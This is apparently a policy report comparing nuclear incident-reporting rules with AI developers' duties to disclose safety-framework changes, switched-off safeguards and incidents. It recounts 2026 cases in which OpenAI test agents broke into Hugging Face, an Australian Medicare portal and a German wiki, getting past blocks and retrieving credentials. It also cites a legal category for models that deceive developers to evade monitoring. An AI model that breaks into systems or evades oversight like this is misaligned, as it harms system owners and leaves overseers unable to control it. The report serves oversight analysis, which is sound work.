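In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026 (NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). But the two proposals most relevant to this section were not due in final form until 26 February and 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The rules finished by November covered other subjects, including the reuse of government test data (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*) and disputed licensing cases (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

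Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the first proposal, a 553-page document from July 2026. The proposal would loosen rule 50.59 in two ways. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. The operator could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC review now required, if it had an acceptable programme for checking its models. The agency also wants to revise the process for changing emergency plans and let all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning. It expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion.

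The second proposal, which followed in September, would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting, according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) had already cut reports of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to end all immediate notification of nonemergency events, and the agency agreed to consider the request.

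There is a fair case for fewer telephone calls. The resident inspectors usually hear about a shutdown anyway, and a duty officer who takes too many trivial calls may miss a serious one. A numerical test could also give more consistent results than arguing over what counts as minimal.

Doing both together is riskier, because the NRC would approve fewer plant changes beforehand and hear less about their effects. The operator would also produce the risk estimates, so the agency needs staff who can question them. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reports.

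### Chernobyl and the neighbours

The American rules apply inside one country, where the government can punish an operator that doesn't call. A foreign government has no such power, and in April 1986 the Soviet Union had no binding general duty to warn its neighbours of a reactor accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had published guidelines on sharing such information in 1985, but they were voluntary.

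Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a test for which the staff had disconnected the emergency cooling system. In the United States, rule 50.59 would have required the operator to assess such a test beforehand, and almost certainly to seek the regulator's approval. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion for more than two and a half days.

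On the morning of Monday 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated most of the staff. Other Swedish stations then reported high readings, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At about 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

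If Moscow had called on the 26th, Poland could have started distributing iodine tablets before the fallout arrived. The tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before exposure or very soon after it. Poland's government was a Soviet ally but had received no warning when Polish scientists detected the fallout on the 28th. It began distributing iodine the next day and eventually gave it to more than ten million children.

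Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it came into force on 27 October. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The country where the accident happened must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected.

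The first notice covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The country must then promptly provide whatever it has on the following points, and update it as the accident develops:

- the facility involved, the likely cause and how the accident may develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release, and its predicted behaviour
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
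- radiation measurements
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

Accidents with nuclear weapons are left to each government's discretion, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours, and the country that had the accident decides whether the release could matter abroad. The country need not report a near miss, such as an event that an American plant would classify as an alert, but some governments do so anyway. In June 2008 Slovenia quickly told its neighbours about a coolant leak at its Krško plant, but it used the form for exercises, so Austria at first thought it was a drill. The European Union then used its own warning system to alert all its members to the leak, which had stayed inside the plant. Slovenia had to apologise for using the wrong form,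 but the warning did little harm.

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur naturally, but no government had given notice of a release. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Calculations based on the wind pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia's weather service confirmed in November that it had measured high levels nearby, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its plants. In 2019 a large group of mostly European scientists concluded that the material had come from reprocessing, most likely at Mayak.

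Even if the release came from the suspected Russian plant, it is uncertain whether Russia broke the convention. The doses elsewhere in Europe were far too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the release did not matter for any other country's safety. But nobody abroad could be sure of that when the cloud appeared, and a prompt message from Russia would have spared other governments weeks of searching for the source. The convention does not give other governments or the IAEA the power to inspect the plant.

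## What AI developers must tell governments when safety measures change

Operators of American nuclear plants need permission to weaken some safeguards and must report within hours if others fail. Companies that train frontier AI models work under no comparable licence. They have had to report to the European Union since August 2025 and to California since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will add their own reporting duties in 2027. These duties mostly concern harm that has already happened and documents that the companies publish, and cover much less of their day-to-day handling of safeguards.

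A developer could have three different things to report. An incident is something that has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model or a cyberattack involving one. A framework change is an edit to the company's safety framework. A change in running safeguards occurs when, for example, an engineer switches off the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. This can happen without anyone editing the framework or coming to harm, so a law that covers only incidents and framework changes won't require the developer to report it.

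### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way for them to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers all three kinds of report, which go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

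A company that signs must give the AI Office its complete framework, and any update within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a log of what changed and why. The company decides how it confirms an update, so it controls when the five days begin. It must also review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance because its safeguards have become much less effective.

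The model report covers changes to safeguards already in use. Before a company puts a model on the European market, it has to explain in it why the risks are acceptable, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and list foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. It must revise the report if something seriously undermines that explanation. When the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the revised report before it releases the changed version. For other causes, such as new evidence that the original tests were misleading, the company only has to revise the report "within a reasonable amount of time".

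Even the stricter rule doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will know about a change in advance. The company must complete the revised report before the change, but has five business days after confirming the report to submit it. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Customers could therefore be using the changed model before the AI Office hears of it. The rule is still useful because it makes the company assess the risk and write down its reasoning while it can still decide against the change.

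For incidents, the code sets four deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain breaches of fundamental rights

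Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, presumably because the drafters thought that a stolen model or a failing power grid could do more damage within days. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* objects that the code leaves the reporting criteria unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

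Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. Under the AI Act it can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models on the market before the rules began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Office also needs enough qualified staff to read the reports it receives, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

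### Three American state laws

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on* (2025), California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and developers with yearly revenues above $500 million have heavier duties. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It doesn't have to send the state a separate notice, so officials have to check the company's website for changes. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment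 of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, theft of the weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. A company whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might therefore have to tell the EU within five days, but would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury.

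California does have some control over safeguards already in use, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that this requirement makes a framework's commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can impose the fines, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But the law doesn't require developers to report that they have broken their own frameworks.

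New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It differs from California's law mainly in its shorter reporting deadline, which gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the last amendments, says the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. If the final text works the same way, a company that takes longer to decide has more time to report. The report can be brief. IRMI lists the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

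The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to Davis Polk. The office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, and California's law has a similar provision. Congress or a federal agency could therefore take over incident reporting without either state having to repeal anything.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Companies must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and must regularly send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). They must also publish a report before deploying a new or substantially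 modified model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The standard deadline for reporting incidents will probably be 72 hours, since a company that has already told New York and Illinois gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

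| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalties and other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Incident: serious harm or security breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | Recalls; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code | Framework: confirmed update | 5 business days | AI Office | Same |
| EU code | Safeguards: deliberate change to a model on the market | Revised report complete before release, delivered within 5 business days of confirmation | AI Office | Same |
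| EU code | Safeguards: other events that undermine the case for accepting the risk | A reasonable time, then 5 business days | AI Office | Same |
| California SB 53 | Incident: critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Framework: material change | 30 days, with reasons | The public | Same |
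| California SB 53 | Safeguards, in part: new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public | Same |
| California SB 53 | Safeguards, in part: assessment of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Same |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident: critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for missing filings |
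| Illinois SB 315 | Incident: critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework: yearly update | Annually, from 2028 | The public | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safeguards, in part: new or substantially modified model | Before release | The public | Same |

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* is the source for the New York penalties and reports that the legislature cut them from $10 million and $30 million. New York's rules on safety frameworks largely follow California's. None of the four texts requires a company to get a government's consent before changing a safeguard.

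### Voluntary arrangements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the federal government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, as reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, deals first with defending the government's own computer systems. Early access presumably gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model.

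Thirty days' notice is longer than any in the European code or the state laws, and it gives the recipient time to act. But it applies to new models, and the details were still secret three months later. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders could not tell whether a company was supposed to tell anyone if it weakened a safeguard after its review.

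The American and British governments also have institutes that test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models on a similar voluntary basis. The institutes normally begin testing when there is a new model, and the American institute mentioned no duty to report later changes in safeguards when it announced its agreements. Testers who keep their access might notice that a filter was no longer in place if they were testing it at the time.

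Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures commits the companies to telling the government when they drop a safeguard. An auditor could catch a company that had quietly done so, but would presumably report to the company first.

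### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this version promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise.

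The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point about competitors to TIME.

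The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, so anyone who relied on the pledge had reason to think the company had allowed for it, even though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little.

Under the policy, Anthropic's board approves any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must then publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it took effect. The policy didn't require Anthropic to brief governments first, so unless it did so privately, they learned of the change when the public did.

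It is uncertain whether any law required Anthropic to publish the change. California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks, and if the policy counted as Anthropic's framework under that law, the company had until 26 March to publish the change and its reasons. But according to a footnote in the policy, Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents. The pledge to pause may therefore never have been part of the framework that California can enforce, in which case Anthropic could drop it without having to publish anything.

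Anthropic has also signed the European code. If the policy was part of its framework under the code, and the board confirmed the new version on 24 February, the AI Office should have received that version by 3 March. The Commission could not enforce this requirement until August. New York's law was not yet in force, and Illinois had not passed one.

Anthropic published immediately, earlier than either deadline required, but it documented the change less well. The policy requires a changelog of the differences between versions, but the entry for version 3.0 only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary elsewhere. Anthropic does explain the change in the introduction, where it admits that the earlier policy had promised to keep risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

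Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May, according to the list on its website. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 took effect 27 days apart. A company that revised its framework at that rate and took the full 30 days California allows for publication could lawfully publish a version after its replacement had taken effect.

### Clauses about rivals

An appendix to the new policy makes three of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

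- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if it has to.
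- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix makes Anthropic's commitment to delay depend on what its rivals do. The effect is similar to letting Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival does, though the appendix never states that it may. Suppose four companies have highly capable models and three can show that the risk is contained. If the fourth is careless and can't, the second commitment doesn't apply, and Anthropic no longer has to keep its promise to wait.

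A more direct clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause set no deadline for this notice and named no government office to receive it.

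One can reasonably defend such clauses. A company that expects to break an absolute promise under pressure does better to state its conditions in advance. Competitors also have some reason to improve their safeguards if they know the company will match them.

But the clauses also weaken the laws that require notice. A company that relaxes a safeguard under a clause in its framework is still following the framework, so it hasn't broken California's law. It also hasn't changed the framework, so it has no new version to publish within 30 days.

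The clauses also depend on information that companies often lack. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't know enough to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. California keeps incident reports and the summaries on internal use confidential, which protects trade secrets but also prevents rivals from seeing them. A company could misjudge a rival and relax its safeguards, and the rival could then relax its own in response to that real change.

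### Switching off a safeguard for a weekend

Suppose a large developer uses a filter to stop its public chatbot from helping with biological weapons. The filter keeps rejecting legitimate medical questions, so engineers switch it off on a Friday and turn on an improved version on Monday. As far as anyone knows, nobody misused the chatbot in between.

If an engineer switched off a model's monitoring and no injury or catastrophic harm resulted, this would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the company would not have to file an incident report. The law does cover one kind of event without any harm, in which a model deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would have 15 days to report such an event.

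SB 53's other duties probably don't apply either. The framework hasn't changed, and the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. The company would have to publish a new report if it had released a substantially modified model, but the law leaves each company to describe in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The filter is usually separate software, so the company could argue that the model hadn't changed. If its framework had promised that the filter would always run, the company would have broken the law, but the state would probably find out only from an employee or a reporter.

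New York's shorter deadline makes no difference if there is no incident to report. The final RAISE Act shares some key definitions with California's law, so the weekend probably wouldn't require a notice in New York either. In Illinois, an auditor might discover what happened, starting in 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the audits are yearly, a public summary is due within 30 days of the company receiving the report, and the state can request the full text. Officials could therefore easily learn of the weekend a year after it happened.

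The European code comes closest to requiring a notice, but it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, switching off the filter is a deliberate change to the model on the market, so the company must complete a new risk assessment first. The code supports this reading because it lists filters among a model's safety measures and counts differences in safeguards as differences between versions of a model. It also instructs companies to interpret their commitments in light of its purpose, which is to control serious risks.

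On the looser reading, the filter isn't part of the model, so the company only has to revise its report within a reasonable time. Once the filter is back on Monday, the company can argue that its original explanation of the risks holds again and the report needs no revision. The strict reading seems better, particularly if the company relied on the filter to justify releasing the model. But a company in a hurry on a Friday afternoon is likely to choose the looser one, and the AI Office can't correct that choice unless it knows what happened.

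Anthropic's policy is more explicit about temporary changes than any of these laws. The company promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, whereas an American reactor operator that departs from its licence in an emergency must report it within an hour. Anthropic also promises to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but that promise doesn't cover temporary changes.

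There are good reasons not to require a notice for every change. Developers adjust their filters constantly, mostly to stop them from blocking harmless requests, and a small regulator would soon stop reading hundreds of reports about minor corrections. This objection is weaker when a company switches off a whole safeguard that its case for releasing the model depends on, since that should happen rarely. Attackers could also use a public notice to time their attempts, but they would not see a confidential one, and California's Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential reports from these companies.

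## When governments were told of the AI incidents and pauses of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI notified the government 83 days later, after taking 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to investigate it. Only better monitoring could have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner, but a reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days that followed.

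The table lists who learned what in the main cases of 2026. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public, from the software company Hugging Face | Somebody had broken into its systems a few days earlier |
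| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own agents had probably done it |
| 30 July | The public, from Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the earliest in April |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | An agent had broken into the Medicare portal on 19 June |
| 18 August | The public, from OpenAI | The company had paused part of its training |
| 31 August | The public, from Anthropic | The company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations |
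| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | The Medicare breach, from an email sent the day before |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | The Medicare breach |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister for government services | The Medicare breach |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | The Medicare breach |
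| 24 September | The public, from the Australian prime minister | The Medicare breach |
| By 25 September | The public, from OpenAI | The company was pausing training and other work on its most capable models |

### Hugging Face and the search through old records

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI could not have given an earlier warning under any reporting rule, because its staff did not know that its agents had carried out the attack.

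Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Branch (2026) objected in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that AI developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what officials get to see. Congress was still seeking details in September, when Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

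The attack also led OpenAI to search its records of earlier tests, where it found the Australian case. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July concerned badly configured tests going back to April, so the oldest event was at least three months old. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

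In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and decided not to disclose it. Reuters revealed the takeover in early September. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a fair description of the harm, but OpenAI alone decided whether the owners of other websites needed to know, and it has admitted some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

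### The Medicare portal

The Australian portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, mostly for researchers. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research spending on medicines. The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the model found a way in and retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

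Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted 84 days between the access and the notice, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats the figure. The gap is 83 days when both dates are taken from the same time zone. Albanese seems to have counted from the Californian date of the access to the Australian date of the notice. The agent gained access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California.

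OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. In early September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that a report about a foreign government's computers had not reached OpenAI's chief executive in three weeks.

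OpenAI eventually gave notice in a five-paragraph email that described the flaw and offered a briefing. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, so they first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening.

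News of the breach then moved slowly up through the government. The agency rated the incident's impact "low", and its head of information security planned to raise it with the minister's office at a regular meeting. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. On the same day, one of the minister's staff asked whether anybody had told the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised", but nobody had. Australia had opened the institute earlier that year to test and study advanced models, and its staff were probably better placed than anyone else in Canberra to question OpenAI about an agent that ignored refusals.

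By then the agent was long gone, and Marles called the effects relatively minor. The more serious effect of the delay was that the flaw stayed open. From 12 August until 15 September, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about for most of that time. Services Australia closed the portal about four days after reading the email, so it could probably have closed it a month earlier if OpenAI had told it on 12 August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

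### What the first notice got wrong

OpenAI wrote in its email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems). The minister's written briefing of 18 September repeated this. Ten days later the company published a fuller account, which, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Stolen credentials may let an intruder return after the owner has fixed the original flaw, so this was one of the facts the agency most needed.

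The government's first public account also needed correcting. On 24 September Marles described the agent's contact with three other sites, run by a national health institute and by the states of New South Wales and Victoria, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that its models had tried and failed to get past access controls at the health institute, and had obtained internal settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. It also said it was unclear whether some of the material in Victoria should have been available.

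Officials in Canberra had their own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September one of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just published reports on six other incidents, and worried that the Medicare breach might be next. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. That was reasonable for a few days while his team looked for further damage, but it meant the Australian public waited another two weeks after the government received its notice.

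### OpenAI's reasons for the delay

OpenAI discovered the break-in late because its staff were not watching these tests closely enough to catch it as it happened. They found it only by reviewing what the company calls billions of test and training runs. The review now reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day on it and has informed over 100 organisations.

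The 29 days after the discovery are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI at first attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon repeated this explanation to the parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October but no longer defended the decision, telling members that "our response here was not good enough" and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

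A company that notifies a hundred organisations before checking could frighten many of them over nothing, and they would soon learn to ignore its messages. But Services Australia could check its own server for the flaw, and did so within days. OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate after a month of investigation.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a second explanation from Kwon, that his colleagues saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts. This explains the choice of inbox but not the month's delay. Legal caution may also have contributed. TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili* reports that the company's lawyers helped draft the email, but this doesn't show that they delayed it, since lawyers can review five paragraphs in an afternoon.

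Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Other critics worried more that nobody in government had been watching. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted developers to give the government regular updates on their tests. That would address the 54 days as well as the 29, if officials could understand the updates.

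In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI promised regular public reports on models that behave in ways it did not intend. The framework sorts cases by how much investigation they need. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready to disclose within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, have no fixed timetable.

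OpenAI confirmed that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably would have too. The framework therefore has no deadline for the incidents in which outsiders most need a warning. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, set the shortest deadlines for the worst events. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of complex cases "as soon as possible", but its first six reports, published six days after it emailed Services Australia, did not mention Medicare.

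The company's practice may have improved faster than its written rules. Kwon told the committee that staff now monitor models in real time during tests, and that the week before, this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. Either way, state officials heard in days instead of months, though the new precautions had evidently not prevented the hack.

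### What Australia plans to require

The parliamentary committee and a government taskforce examined the breach separately. The committee questioned the companies at a public hearing, where OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting and Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. The taskforce carried out a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

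CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to notify the government immediately when their models misbehave, but the commitment is probably weaker than that. The Ukrainian site UA.News, summarising the Guardian, reports that the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting within set times. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the length of the reporting period was still unclear. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, would set out a proper way to notify the government. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, legislation is planned for 2027, and until then disclosure remains at the companies' discretion.

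The government also plans a new regulator that can test models and impose penalties. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties. This protection is sensible, since OpenAI drew most of its public criticism in Australia by reporting a breach it could probably have kept secret. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing harm. The federal police had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

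The review's other proposals might have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. They would require developers to keep safety controls in place throughout development, identify serious risks and accept independent evaluation. If regulators enforce those duties during internal tests, a company should find it harder to overlook a break-in for that long.

### Pauses and restarts

The companies also changed their safety posture during these months by stopping work they considered risky and later resuming some of it. On 18 August, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In a statement that month, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned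 behavior throughout all of training".

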